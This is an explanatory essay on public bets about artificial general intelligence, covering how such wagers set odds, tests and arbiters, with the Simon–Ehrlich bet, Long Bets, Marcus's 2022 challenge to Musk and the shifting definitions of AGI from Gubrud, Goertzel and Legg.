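# Public wagers on artificial general intelligence: how they are defined, checked and judged

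## What a public wager on AI consists of

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, announced a bet on 30 December 2024. The terms appear in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a post on Marcus's newsletter. If AI systems can perform eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

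A public wager is a bet between named people on terms they publish in advance. Since 2022, several prominent commentators have offered or made such bets about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI with broad, flexible ability at or above the human level. People disagree about what exactly AGI means, which causes most of the difficulty in betting on it.

### The parts

A wager has nine parts, though bettors sometimes leave one or two of them unstated.

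| Part | What it fixes | In the Marcus–Brundage bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parties | Who stands to gain or lose | Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage |
| Claim | The statement that will prove true or false | AI systems can perform at least 8 of the 10 tasks |
| Deadline | When the claim must have come true | End of 2027 |
| Definition | What the disputed word means | No formal definition; both men agree that 8 of 10 would be strong evidence of generality |
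| Operational test | Observable tasks or figures that stand in for the definition | Ten tasks, with a threshold of eight |
| Arbiter | Who decides, if the facts leave room for doubt | A panel that both men must agree on |
| Odds | The ratio between the two sums at risk | 10:1 |
| Stakes | The sums themselves, and who receives them | $2,000 against $20,000, to charity |
| Published record | The text to which everyone can later return | The joint post |

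An offer that nobody has accepted is only a challenge because it has one party, even if it includes a claim, a test and a large sum of money.

The parts also depend on each other. The arbiter has almost nothing to do if the claim concerns a figure that a statistics office publishes, but has nearly all the power if the claim is vague. Moving a threshold from eight tasks to nine changes a bettor's prospects, as changing the odds does, so a reader learns very little from the odds without knowing the test.

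### Odds and the break-even probability

Suppose Ana thinks that an AI system will pass some agreed test by the deadline, and Ben thinks that none will. Ana puts up $30, Ben puts up $10, and the winner takes the lot. Ana is risking $30 to win $10. Let *p* be the chance that she wins. On average she gains *p* × $10 and loses (1 − *p*) × $30, and these cancel when

*p* × 10 = (1 − *p*) × 30, so *p* = 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%.

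A bettor's break-even probability is the amount risked divided by the sum of the amount risked and the amount to be won. Ana risks $30 to win $10, so hers is 30 / (30 + 10), or 75%. Over a hundred such bets with a 75% chance of winning, she would on average win $10 seventy-five times and lose $30 twenty-five times, so her winnings and losses would both total $750. Ben is betting that no system passes, and his break-even probability for that outcome is 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%.

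If Ana and Ben care only about the expected money, Ana's acceptance implies that she puts the chance of a pass at 75% or higher, and Ben's implies that he puts it at 75% or lower. Their acceptance doesn't show how far from 75% their estimates are. Ana might think 76% or 99%, and Ben might think 70% or find the whole idea absurd. The economist Robin Hanson (1990) gave a similar example in *Could Gambling Save Science*. He imagined Alfred Wegener, the meteorologist whose theory of continental drift geologists long dismissed, offering a small bet on it at 1-4 odds. Risking 1 to win 4 breaks even at a 20% chance, and Hanson read the offer as a claim of "at least" that chance of vindication.

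The odds a bettor accepts put a bound on their belief, but the belief can be far from that bound. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two forum users, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), each stated a probability. Remmelt thought his chance of winning was roughly 25%, while Marcus put it at about 4%. Any odds with a break-even point between those figures would have suited both of them, so a reader who saw only the odds could not have worked out either number.

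Even the bound is only as reliable as the assumption that the bettor is motivated by money. A person may bet for publicity, or to make a point. Hanson noted that how much people should bet depends on their attitude to risk and on what they already stand to gain or lose from the outcome, as well as on their beliefs. In an example relevant to AI, he added that few people would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it, because they would collect the winnings only when money no longer mattered to them.

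Refusing a bet is even weaker evidence of what someone believes. Someone who declines Ana's offer may agree with her or suspect a catch in the wording. Hanson thought this suspicion was reasonable when a stranger offers a bet on an odd subject, because the offer itself is information.

### Simon, Ehrlich and five metals

The best-known precursor of these bets is the 1980 wager between Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, and the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich expected growing population and consumption to make resources scarce. Simon expected scarcity to raise prices only until somebody found more of the material or a substitute. He challenged Ehrlich to pick any five raw materials and bet on their prices. Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren chose copper, chrome, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to Marketplace (2025), they would win if the inflation-adjusted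 prices were higher in September 1990 than in September 1980.

By Donella Meadows's account, the bettors worked out how much of each of five metals $200 would buy in 1980, and agreed that the loser would pay the winner the change in the price of those amounts. World population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell, and Ehrlich owed Simon $576.07. Because the payment equalled the price change, nobody had to negotiate odds. The risk was still unequal, since Ehrlich's side could lose at most the $1,000 that the metals had cost in 1980, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

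Simon and Ehrlich bet on a claim that an ordinary price series could settle. Both sides accepted that Simon had won, and Ehrlich's side paid, but they still disagreed about whether the result mattered. "The bet doesn't mean anything," Ehrlich said, and he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says on the way down that things are going well so far.

That could be sour grapes, but it has some merit. The bet covered only five metals over ten years, a small sample for such a broad argument. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), an obituary by a friend of thirty years and so not a neutral source, mentions later work by economists showing that Simon would have lost the same bet in other decades.

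The second bet, which never took place, is more useful for thinking about AI. Simon wanted to bet again, and Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed fifteen trends that they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, air pollution in Asia, the number of plant and animal species and gaps in wealth. Simon refused because he thought these trends were too disconnected from human welfare. Whatever he expected the carbon dioxide figures to do, he would not accept them as a measure of what the two sides were arguing about. In the first bet, both sides had accepted metal prices as a proxy, a measurable outcome that stands in for the disputed question, but they could not agree on one for the second.

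### Hanson's case for betting on science

Hanson wanted to make bets of this kind a normal part of science. He complained that academic institutions reward people for being popular and telling a good story, and only loosely for being right. Someone who backs an unfashionable idea gets little credit when it succeeds decades later, and those who confidently dismissed it face almost no consequences. Betting would make people risk money on their confident claims.

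He found a precedent from around 1651. Established physicians had shut chemical physicians out of the British medical schools, and the chemical physicians challenged them to a test. They would take 200 or 500 poor patients with fevers and similar complaints and divide them into two halves by lot. Each side would treat one half, and they would then count the funerals. Both sides would deposit 300 florins. This challenge already had most of the parts of a public wager, including an operational test much like a clinical trial.

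Hanson's own proposal was a market, which he called "idea futures", and much of his paper is about how to run it. In his simplest case, John and Mary bet $5 each on rain and hand the money to Frank, whom both trust. Hanson then divides Frank's job among a bank that holds the stakes, an author who words the claims, and a judging organisation that agrees beforehand to give a verdict by some date, for a fee. Anyone may trade. If a coupon worth "$10 if it rains on Monday" sells for $3.20, the price represents a rough consensus that the chance of rain is 32%. This partly solves the problem with bounds, because traders who think the price is wrong can keep buying or selling until it moves. Two people making a single bet, whom Hanson described as a very thin market, produce no such price.

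Wagers on AGI have mostly been thin in this sense. Two of their features come from Hanson. One person words the claim and another judges it, and anyone who speaks with great confidence is expected to risk at least a token sum. Hanson expected this only of people who insist they are right and ask why others won't agree, not of everyone who floats an idea.

### Long Bets

In 2002 Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly launched Long Bets, a Long Now Foundation website meant as a permanent place for bets between two people. Wired wrote at the launch that people tend to remember only the few predictions that come true, because those are the ones their authors bring up. The site was meant to fix this problem.

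A prediction on Long Bets must run for at least two years and concern something of social or scientific importance. The predictor writes an argument for it under a real name and pays $50 to publish it. Anyone may challenge it with a counter-argument, but the prediction becomes a bet only when the predictor accepts the challenger and the two agree on stakes of at least $200 each. Both pay their stakes at the start, and the winner's charity receives the money. If they later disagree about who won, the Long Now Foundation decides. There are no partial wins, and the odds are always even, on the theory that a plain win or loss forces people to write clear terms.

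At even odds, a bettor needs a 50% chance of winning to break even, so someone who gives an event a 20% chance has no reason to bet on it, even if everyone else says 1%. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the essayist Gwern Branwen added the cost of locking the money away. If the stakes grow at 3% a year in the Long Bets fund and could have grown at 7% in the stock market (both are his assumptions), a bettor needs a 54% chance of winning to come out ahead after two years and 73% after ten. Beyond about eighteen years, even a bettor who was certain to win would do better in the stock market. Branwen counted only 29 registered bets by February 2017 and thought Long Bets should close.

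Long Bets did not work as a prediction market, but its template for publishing bets has lasted better. In what was intended as its first bet, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002) gives the claim, the 27-year duration, the $20,000 stakes, both charities and each man's argument on a single page. By Branwen's arithmetic, neither man can have bet for the money. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) reported that when Marcus challenged Elon Musk to a bet in 2022, Kelly offered to host it alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's.

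The Turing test needed more detailed rules before anyone could bet on it. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine has shown human-level intelligence if human judges cannot tell it from a person in typed conversation, but he did not specify how long the conversation should last or how expert the judges should be. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out rules to fill the gaps. Three judges each interview one computer and three humans for two hours apiece, 24 hours in all. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The rules also define "human" to exclude anyone with a neural implant.

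### Why AGI is harder to bet on than tin

Simon and Ehrlich bet on the future prices of metals such as tin. They could settle the bet in 1990 by checking the prices, because nobody disputed what counted as tin. Two people betting on AGI can watch the same systems and accept every test result, yet still disagree about whether those systems are AGI.

Early in 2026, an essay in *Nature* claimed that AGI had already arrived, and Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that it had not. They accepted that AI systems had strong benchmark scores, wrote fluently and had correctly solved some open problems in mathematics, but they disputed that this amounted to AGI. They argued that AGI has always meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that the essay had redefined it. They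 noted that others define AGI in economic terms, as the ability to do a large share of useful human work. Another benchmark result would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what AGI means.

Company executives disagree just as much about whether AGI has arrived. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he was "70 to 80% there", while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had been achieved. Huang meant an AI agent that builds a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%, and Marcus would presumably agree. If Huang and Marcus had bet a few years earlier on whether "AGI will exist by 2026" and written down nothing else, each could claim the money in good faith.

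Hanson advised choosing claims close to direct observation, such as the bond angle of a new molecule, over claims about things like the nature of consciousness. He also suggested allowing a third verdict, "too vague to judge", so that people could bet on what the answer would be if there turned out to be one. He admitted that this fails if it never becomes clear whether opinions will converge. Claims about what AI systems can do are mostly close to direct observation, but whether to call the result general intelligence may not be something observation can settle.

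Bettors can leave the term "AGI" in the claim and let an arbiter decide whether it applies. The wager is then partly a forecast of how the arbiter uses the term, and the break-even probability applies to the ruling. Bettors can also replace the term with an operational test. This makes the bet much easier to settle, but the loser can pay without changing his opinion about AGI, much as Ehrlich kept his opinion about scarcity after losing his bet. Kurzweil and Kapor chose a test, but their rules permit amendments if the procedure proves inconsistent with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine. An argument about what counts as intelligence could therefore still lead to changes in the test.

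## The 2022 challenge to Elon Musk and the definition Shane Legg approved

On 30 May 2022 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, tweeted in reply to Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. According to Techlife, he thought the same about people on Mars. He did not explain what he meant by AGI.

Marcus offered on Twitter to bet against Musk. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested placing the bet on Long Bets. Musk answered neither of them, and on 31 May Marcus set out his terms in an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022).

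### The open letter

Four of Marcus's five points are reasons to think 2029 is too early. Musk had a poor record with dates. In 2015 he said that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and according to Marcus he had said much the same every year since. AI systems also handled rare events badly, because they learned mostly from data about ordinary situations. A few weeks earlier, for example, a "summoned" Tesla had driven into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. Marcus added that intelligence has many parts, and that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, was decent at recognising objects but much weaker at planning and language. Finally, he thought nobody had a good method for building complex cognitive systems, so fixing one fault often created another.

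In the fifth point, which is about the bet, Marcus called the term AGI "pretty vague" and thought this was bad for both sides. Press coverage of Musk's tweet supports him. VentureBeat (2022) explained AGI as the ability to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can, so a system that was hopeless at a single task would fail. A few days later, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, described it as AI with "the power and flexibility of human intelligence", which a less complete system might satisfy. Although Marcus co-wrote that article, its description differs slightly from the one in his own letter.

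Marcus proposed a set of ground rules: a definition, five tasks that he predicted AI would not manage in 2029, a threshold of three tasks, and a stake of $100,000. He asked Musk to get in touch so that they could agree on the rules, but a week later he had heard nothing. Musk neither accepted nor disputed the definition.

### What the sentence requires

The letter repeats a definition that Marcus had already tweeted. He used AGI as a label for any intelligence that was "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

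The letter has an ellipsis after the words "any intelligence". *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives the missing words as "there might be many". Marcus was allowing for several kinds of AGI, built in different ways. The paper, from Google DeepMind, compares nine attempts to define AGI, including the one in the letter. One of its eight authors is Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder whose approval Marcus reported.

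"General" refers to breadth. Marcus contrasted AGI with narrow AI, such as a program that plays chess or one that predicts how proteins fold, which may be superb at its job and useless at anything else. He later added to the letter that a single system would have to complete all three tasks, because three separate programs would not count as general.

"Flexible" is harder to separate from "general". Morris and colleagues took "flexible" to imply metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills. On that reading, a program with ten thousand fixed skills that could never learn another would be general but not flexible. Marcus distinguished the two words less sharply in a 2023 newsletter post, where he described generality itself as "the ability to cope with new things".

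The letter doesn't explain "resourcefulness", and Morris and colleagues comment on the other qualities but not this one. In ordinary use, a resourceful person gets results even when tools or information are missing. This fits Marcus's complaint about rare events, where he credited people with "a whole raft of techniques for reasoning with incomplete information". For example, drivers know to stop for a jet in their path, though very few have practised for it.

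"Reliability" is the quality that most clearly ruled out the systems of 2022. Wadhwa and Marcus accepted that AI could already hold entertaining conversations about virtually any topic, but said it regularly made bizarre errors. Morris and colleagues treated reliability as the part of the definition about performance (how well a system does things) rather than breadth (how many things it does). In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues used the same distinction to reply that if a model can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct, it does not yet perform well enough for its breadth to count.

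The comparison with humans grammatically applies only to resourcefulness and reliability, so the sentence sets no level for flexibility or generality. It also leaves open which humans Marcus had in mind. Morris and colleagues raised that question about a different definition, and the level required on their own scale depends heavily on the answer. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper that Legg also co-wrote, proposed testing systems against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The median member of that group is presumably worse at programming than the median programmer, so a system could match the former and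 fall well short of the latter.

Marcus's tasks don't settle which group he meant. He arranged them from the easiest for most humans to those needing a high degree of expertise, so the standard is an ordinary person for the first tasks and a specialist for the last. The sentence can still be an adequate description of AGI, but this ambiguity makes it a poor rule for paying out $100,000. Marcus evidently agreed, since he immediately added that the bettors ought to operationalize it.

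### Legg's approval

Marcus wrote in a footnote to the definition in his letter that Legg had coined the term artificial general intelligence "in its current usage" for a book Ben Goertzel was putting together. He added that Legg "said he was happy with my definition".

In the letter, Marcus only paraphrased Legg's approval of the definition. He did not say whether Legg had suggested any changes or commented on the five tasks.

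Marcus has told the story at least twice since. In the 2023 post he recalled offering his definition and asking Legg about it, and he quoted what Legg had said "when asked how he would define AGI". This describes Legg giving his own definition, which is not quite the same as approving Marcus's, though Marcus's point was that they did not disagree in 2022. They disagreed by the time of the post, because Legg had just offered a definition that Marcus considered much less demanding.

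In a later account, *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus went further, writing that he had based the definition on conversations with both Goertzel and Legg, and that both "signed off". He added that Peter Voss, another AI researcher with a claim to the term, was also fine with it. Marcus dated all this to May 2023, which cannot be right, because the definition is in his letter of May 2022. This small error is a reason to prefer the letter's version where the accounts differ.

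Outside Marcus's posts, no 2022 statement has turned up in which Legg endorses the definition in his own words. Goertzel commented publicly at the time, but about the tasks, not the definition. According to Wadhwa and Marcus, he tweeted that he thought passing the tasks would signify real progress, which is a weaker claim than saying that a system that passed them would be AGI. Marcus's accounts do not mention Mark Gubrud, who had used the term AGI before any of these men, and no comment from Gubrud on the definition has turned up.

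The closest Legg has come to publishing an opinion of Marcus's definition is the 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues, which he co-wrote. The paper has eight authors, so no single remark can safely be attributed to him. It is fairly favourable, describing the definition as capturing both generality and performance and calling its mention of flexibility "noteworthy". This makes Legg's approval easy to believe, although Marcus is the only source for it.

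### Who coined "AGI"

Marcus had reason to ask Legg, who is one of several people who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" or brought it into its current use. They did not all mean the same thing by it.

Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, is the earliest known user of the term "artificial general intelligence". His 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, is about arms races. He feared that self-replicating factories, or a military production system run entirely by advanced AI, would push evenly matched states towards striking first. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can acquire and reason with general knowledge. Such systems could also be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Burnell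 and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more abstract than it was.

Morris and colleagues objected that Gubrud defined AGI partly by its likeness to the brain. The objection fits the first clause of his definition, but he went on to write that such systems need not be modelled on the brain or be conscious. His criterion was whether they could replace human brains in work such as running a factory or planning a battle.

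Legg came up with the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues date this to 2001. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but came to prefer it to the alternatives.

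Kurzweil's term "strong AI" was already in use, but Goertzel thought it implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed rude to the people who built them. Philosophers were also using it for John Searle's idea that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. The new phrase, "artificial general intelligence", had the advantage of echoing the g factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

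Goertzel sounded less certain about the credit in an interview, AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*. He thought that either Legg or Voss had suggested the term in a private email discussion, and that perhaps both believed they had invented it. He was clearer that he had put it on the cover of the book and spread it from there. He learned of Gubrud's paper only later, and joked that he was waiting for some Russian to turn up with a publication from 1953.

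Marcus was therefore careful to write "in its current usage", which allows for Gubrud's earlier use of the term. He still credits Legg slightly more firmly than Goertzel did in the interview.

Gubrud and the book each supplied a definition, and Marcus's differs from both. Burnell and colleagues quote the one in the book.

| | Gubrud (1997) | Goertzel and Pennachin's book | Marcus (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
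| Breadth | Nearly any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence | A variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts | "General" |
| Handling the new | Acquires general knowledge and reasons with it | Learns to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created | "Flexible" |
| Reliability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Comparable to humans or better |
| Human comparison | Rivals or surpasses the brain in complexity and speed | None | Applies to resourcefulness and reliability |
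| Further requirement | None | A reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control | Resourcefulness |

Marcus's definition is the only one of the three that mentions reliability, the quality he thought current systems most lacked. It also leaves out self-understanding and self-control, which the book's definition requires. If Legg was happy with Marcus's definition, he accepted a real change from the one in the book he had helped to name.

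Marcus later complained that OpenAI had defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, moving away from the cognitive criteria generally used in the field. The book supports him. Gubrud's definition, the oldest, supports him only in part, because it combines a cognitive criterion with a test of whether the system can take over people's work.

### The sentence and the tasks

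Legg approved the definition, but it would not have decided the bet. Under Marcus's terms, Musk would win if an AI system could do at least three of the five tasks in 2029, and Marcus would win otherwise, so nobody would have had to judge whether the system was flexible or resourceful.

Marcus adapted the tasks from something that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had just written at the request of someone working with Metaculus, a forecasting website. The tasks range from following the plot of a film to translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form. By Marcus's account, his side of the argument chose the tasks and the threshold of three, and he did not report that Legg had approved either.

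A person could easily accept Marcus's definition but reject the tasks meant to test it, and Morris and colleagues came close to doing so. They thought it valuable to attach a benchmark to a definition, and allowed that failing some of the tasks might show that a system is not AGI. But they found it "unclear" that passing them would be enough to show that it is. They also pointed out that one task, working as a cook in an arbitrary kitchen, needs a robot body, whereas they held that a system should not need physical abilities to count as AGI. Legg co-wrote the paper, so he put his name both to its favourable reading of Marcus's definition and to its doubts about the test that would have settled the bet.

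Later writers have tended to present Marcus's definition of AGI and the three-of-five rule together. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists them as a single entry among its sample definitions. A reader who has heard that Legg approved the definition could easily assume that he approved the rule as well.

Wadhwa and Marcus omitted the definition Legg approved from the most widely circulated version of the challenge. When they repeated the offer in Fortune on 3 June 2022, they wrote that AI would have to meet at least three of the five benchmarks before anyone could say that AGI had been achieved.

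## What an originator's approval is worth

Marcus had good reasons to mention Legg's approval in his letter to Musk. A sceptic who writes his own definition of AGI and stakes $100,000 on it can expect people to say that he invented a convenient meaning. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares such cases to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which may be sound but is less fit for public use because its author has an interest in the result. Legg had no money on the bet, had helped bring the term into use, and worked for a company that was trying to build AGI, so he was well placed to notice if Marcus's wording was unfair to the people building these systems.

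The other reason is that the approval left a dated record. As AI systems improve, people can easily forget what they would once have called AGI, or remember it in a way that suits them. In 2023 Marcus could point to a sentence from May 2022 and argue that other people had changed their minds since.

Only the first of these benefits depends on who Legg is. A dated text is just as useful if nobody famous has approved it.

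### Legg's later definitions

In 2023 Legg wrote on X that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that humans can typically do. He thought it was not too far off. Marcus called this a subtle redefinition that dramatically moved the goalposts, and compared it to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. The 2022 sentence had included resourcefulness and reliability, and two of the five tasks Marcus offered Musk were beyond ordinary untrained people. Legg thought the sceptics had moved the goalposts. He wrote that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans would fail, and that this only showed how much progress AI had made.

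Marcus was right that the wording had changed, but his paraphrases made Legg's standard look lower than it was. He described it as beating untrained people "on many tasks" or "most of the time", but Legg had written "virtually all". To meet it, a system would have to beat a typical person at handling unusual situations on the road and at answering questions about a film it had just watched, both of which Marcus listed as things machines could not do. His examples are good evidence that no machine had met Legg's standard in 2023, but they don't show that the standard was low.

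Marcus also argued that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human, and that no real AGI would fail at multi-digit arithmetic. That is a reasonable demand, but it is stricter than his own definition, which requires only reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" that of humans. Marcus himself said that people are bad at multi-digit arithmetic, so a system with human-level reliability would be bad at it too. Both men had moved away from the 2022 sentence, in opposite directions.

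In Dwarkesh Patel's October 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg described AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, "possibly more", so it no longer had to be better than a typical person. Nobody can list everything people can do, so he proposed testing for AGI in two stages. The system would first have to reach human performance on a very broad suite of tests. People would then search for something that humans can typically do and the machine cannot. If they made a real effort and found nothing, Legg would accept that the machine was probably AGI.

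The search restores some of the reliability that Legg's post on X left out, because a system that makes bizarre errors would be easy to catch. It doesn't settle how hard people must search, but Legg was more specific in a later interview with the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry. He wanted teams to search for months with full access to every detail of the system, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

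"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues, including Legg, replaced the single threshold with a scale. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* explained that the scale has six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". ChatGPT, which people were already using, qualified as "emerging AGI" because it equalled or slightly beat an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. But according to Aguilera Briones, the paper reserved "Competent", the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI, for systems that did not yet exist. That level is stricter than Legg's post because it compares the system with skilled adults, but looser because it covers only "most" cognitive tasks. The paper did not say which tasks to use, or how many.

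Legg added another scale in his conversation with Fry. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. Two people who bet on "AGI as Shane Legg defines it" could disagree by several years about when one of them had won, even if Legg's forecast was exactly right.

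The most detailed proposal Legg has co-authored is a Google DeepMind paper from March 2026. In it, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition. They would test a system on each faculty, give the same tasks to a sample of adults, and calculate the percentage of the people the system outperforms. They want to keep the test questions private and have an independent third party audit the results.

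A system that scored above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, and the authors expect it would perform well in many real-world contexts, but they don't say it would be AGI. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, took the median on all ten to be their threshold. That is a natural reading, but the authors also describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten and don't call that AGI either. Anyone using this framework in a bet would still have to choose the pass mark.

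| Definition or standard | Comparison | Breadth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marcus's sentence, which Legg approved (2022) | Humans, without saying which | "General" |
| Legg's post on X (2023) | Better than a typical human | Virtually all cognitive tasks people can typically do |
| Legg's interview with Patel (2023) | What people can typically do | The same sorts of cognitive tasks |
| "Competent AGI" in Morris and colleagues (2023) | At least the median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks |
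| "Full AGI" in Legg's interview with Fry | Includes exceptional human achievements | The whole range of human cognition |
| Burnell and colleagues (2026) | Adults with at least an upper secondary education | Ten faculties, with no pass mark for AGI |

Since 2023 Legg has fairly consistently based AGI on what people can typically do, but the people, the tasks and the required level have all varied. Marcus's charge that Legg lowered the bar oversimplifies this record. Legg's approval in 2022 is evidence of what he accepted at that time, so a bettor who wanted to rely on "Legg's definition" would need to specify which version.

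### Gubrud, Legg and Goertzel disagree

Legg's earliest formal account did not mention humans at all. In 2007 he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a mathematical measure of intelligence. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. An environment could be a maze, a game of chess or something much stranger. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the simplest environments count most. An agent scores well if it succeeds in many different environments, and a program that can only play chess scores badly.

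Legg told Patel why he had moved on from this measure. The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, called the reference machine, and the theory does not specify which one to use. If an environment takes 10 bits to describe on one machine and 20 on another, its weight falls from 1/1,024 to about one in a million, and changes like this can reverse the ranking of two agents. There is also no general procedure for computing K. Since he had to choose some weighting, Legg thought it natural to emphasise the kinds of environments people live in, which led him to use human intelligence as the yardstick. This reasoning makes it harder to dismiss his later definitions as a convenience for his employer. The measure itself would not have helped Marcus and Musk, because it gives each agent a score without setting a threshold for AGI.

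The two men most responsible for the current use of the term "artificial general intelligence" disagree about whether its definition should refer to human abilities. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel, who put Legg's phrase on the cover of a book, said in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Legg has called the things people can typically do "the natural minimum bar", according to Kahn.

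A system could also meet Gubrud's 1997 definition without meeting the one in Goertzel and Pennachin's book. It might plan a battle or run a factory as well as any person, but only on detailed instructions and with no understanding of itself. Such a system could do the work Gubrud had in mind, but it would lack the "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control that the book requires. Kahn objected that the book's definition doesn't explain what counts as a reasonable degree.

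Marcus later said that both Legg and Goertzel had approved his sentence. Their agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the sentence is loose enough for Legg to have his human yardstick in mind and for Goertzel to think mainly of open-ended learning. At least one of them would probably have rejected a sentence precise enough to settle a bet.

### Who decides what a word means

In his 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that people can use a word successfully without being able to identify the thing it refers to. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because he relied on other speakers who could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Someone buying a gold ring likewise means gold, even though only a few people know how to test for it.

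On this account, people should defer to those who can identify a thing, whether or not they named it. If a descendant of whoever first said "gold" disagreed with a chemist about whether a ring was gold, people would believe the chemist. Legg's decades of work on machine intelligence might give him special authority over what counts as AGI, but having suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" does not.

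Experts on AGI lack the shared tests that chemists have for gold. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning the first large language models. In the same article Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. Anyone who defers to present experts must first choose which ones, and that choice largely determines the answer.

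Aguilera Briones suggests why definitions of intelligence don't converge. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", terms in politics, art and morality that both describe and praise, so competent speakers keep disagreeing about them whatever the evidence. Intelligence has several of the features Gallie listed, though Aguilera Briones does not claim it has all of them. Researchers who score an AI's skill at tasks, its profile on psychological tests or its efficiency at learning are measuring three different quantities, and more data on one doesn't rule out the others.

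Putnam also thought that the world helps to fix what a word means. He imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that it would not be water, because people had attached the word "water" to samples of a real substance, which turned out to be H₂O. Gubrud and Legg had no sample of AGI to point to. The nearest thing is human intelligence, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls it the only existing example of general intelligence. But it isn't obvious which features of human intelligence a machine must share to count as AGI. Perhaps it has to work somewhat as a human mind does, as a sample of water has to be H₂O. Or perhaps only what it can do matters, just as a sundial and a quartz watch are both clocks because they tell the time, though they have almost nothing in common inside.

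Bettors don't have to resolve any of this, because they can stipulate what AGI means in their bet. A lexicographer can be wrong about how people use a word, but two people who write "in this bet, AGI means the following" can't be mistaken about what it means there, though they can be vague or fail to agree. Aguilera Briones complains that most definitions of AGI are stipulations presented as descriptions, and that they hide choices about which humans to compare with, on which tasks and under what conditions. The parties to a bet can make those choices openly.

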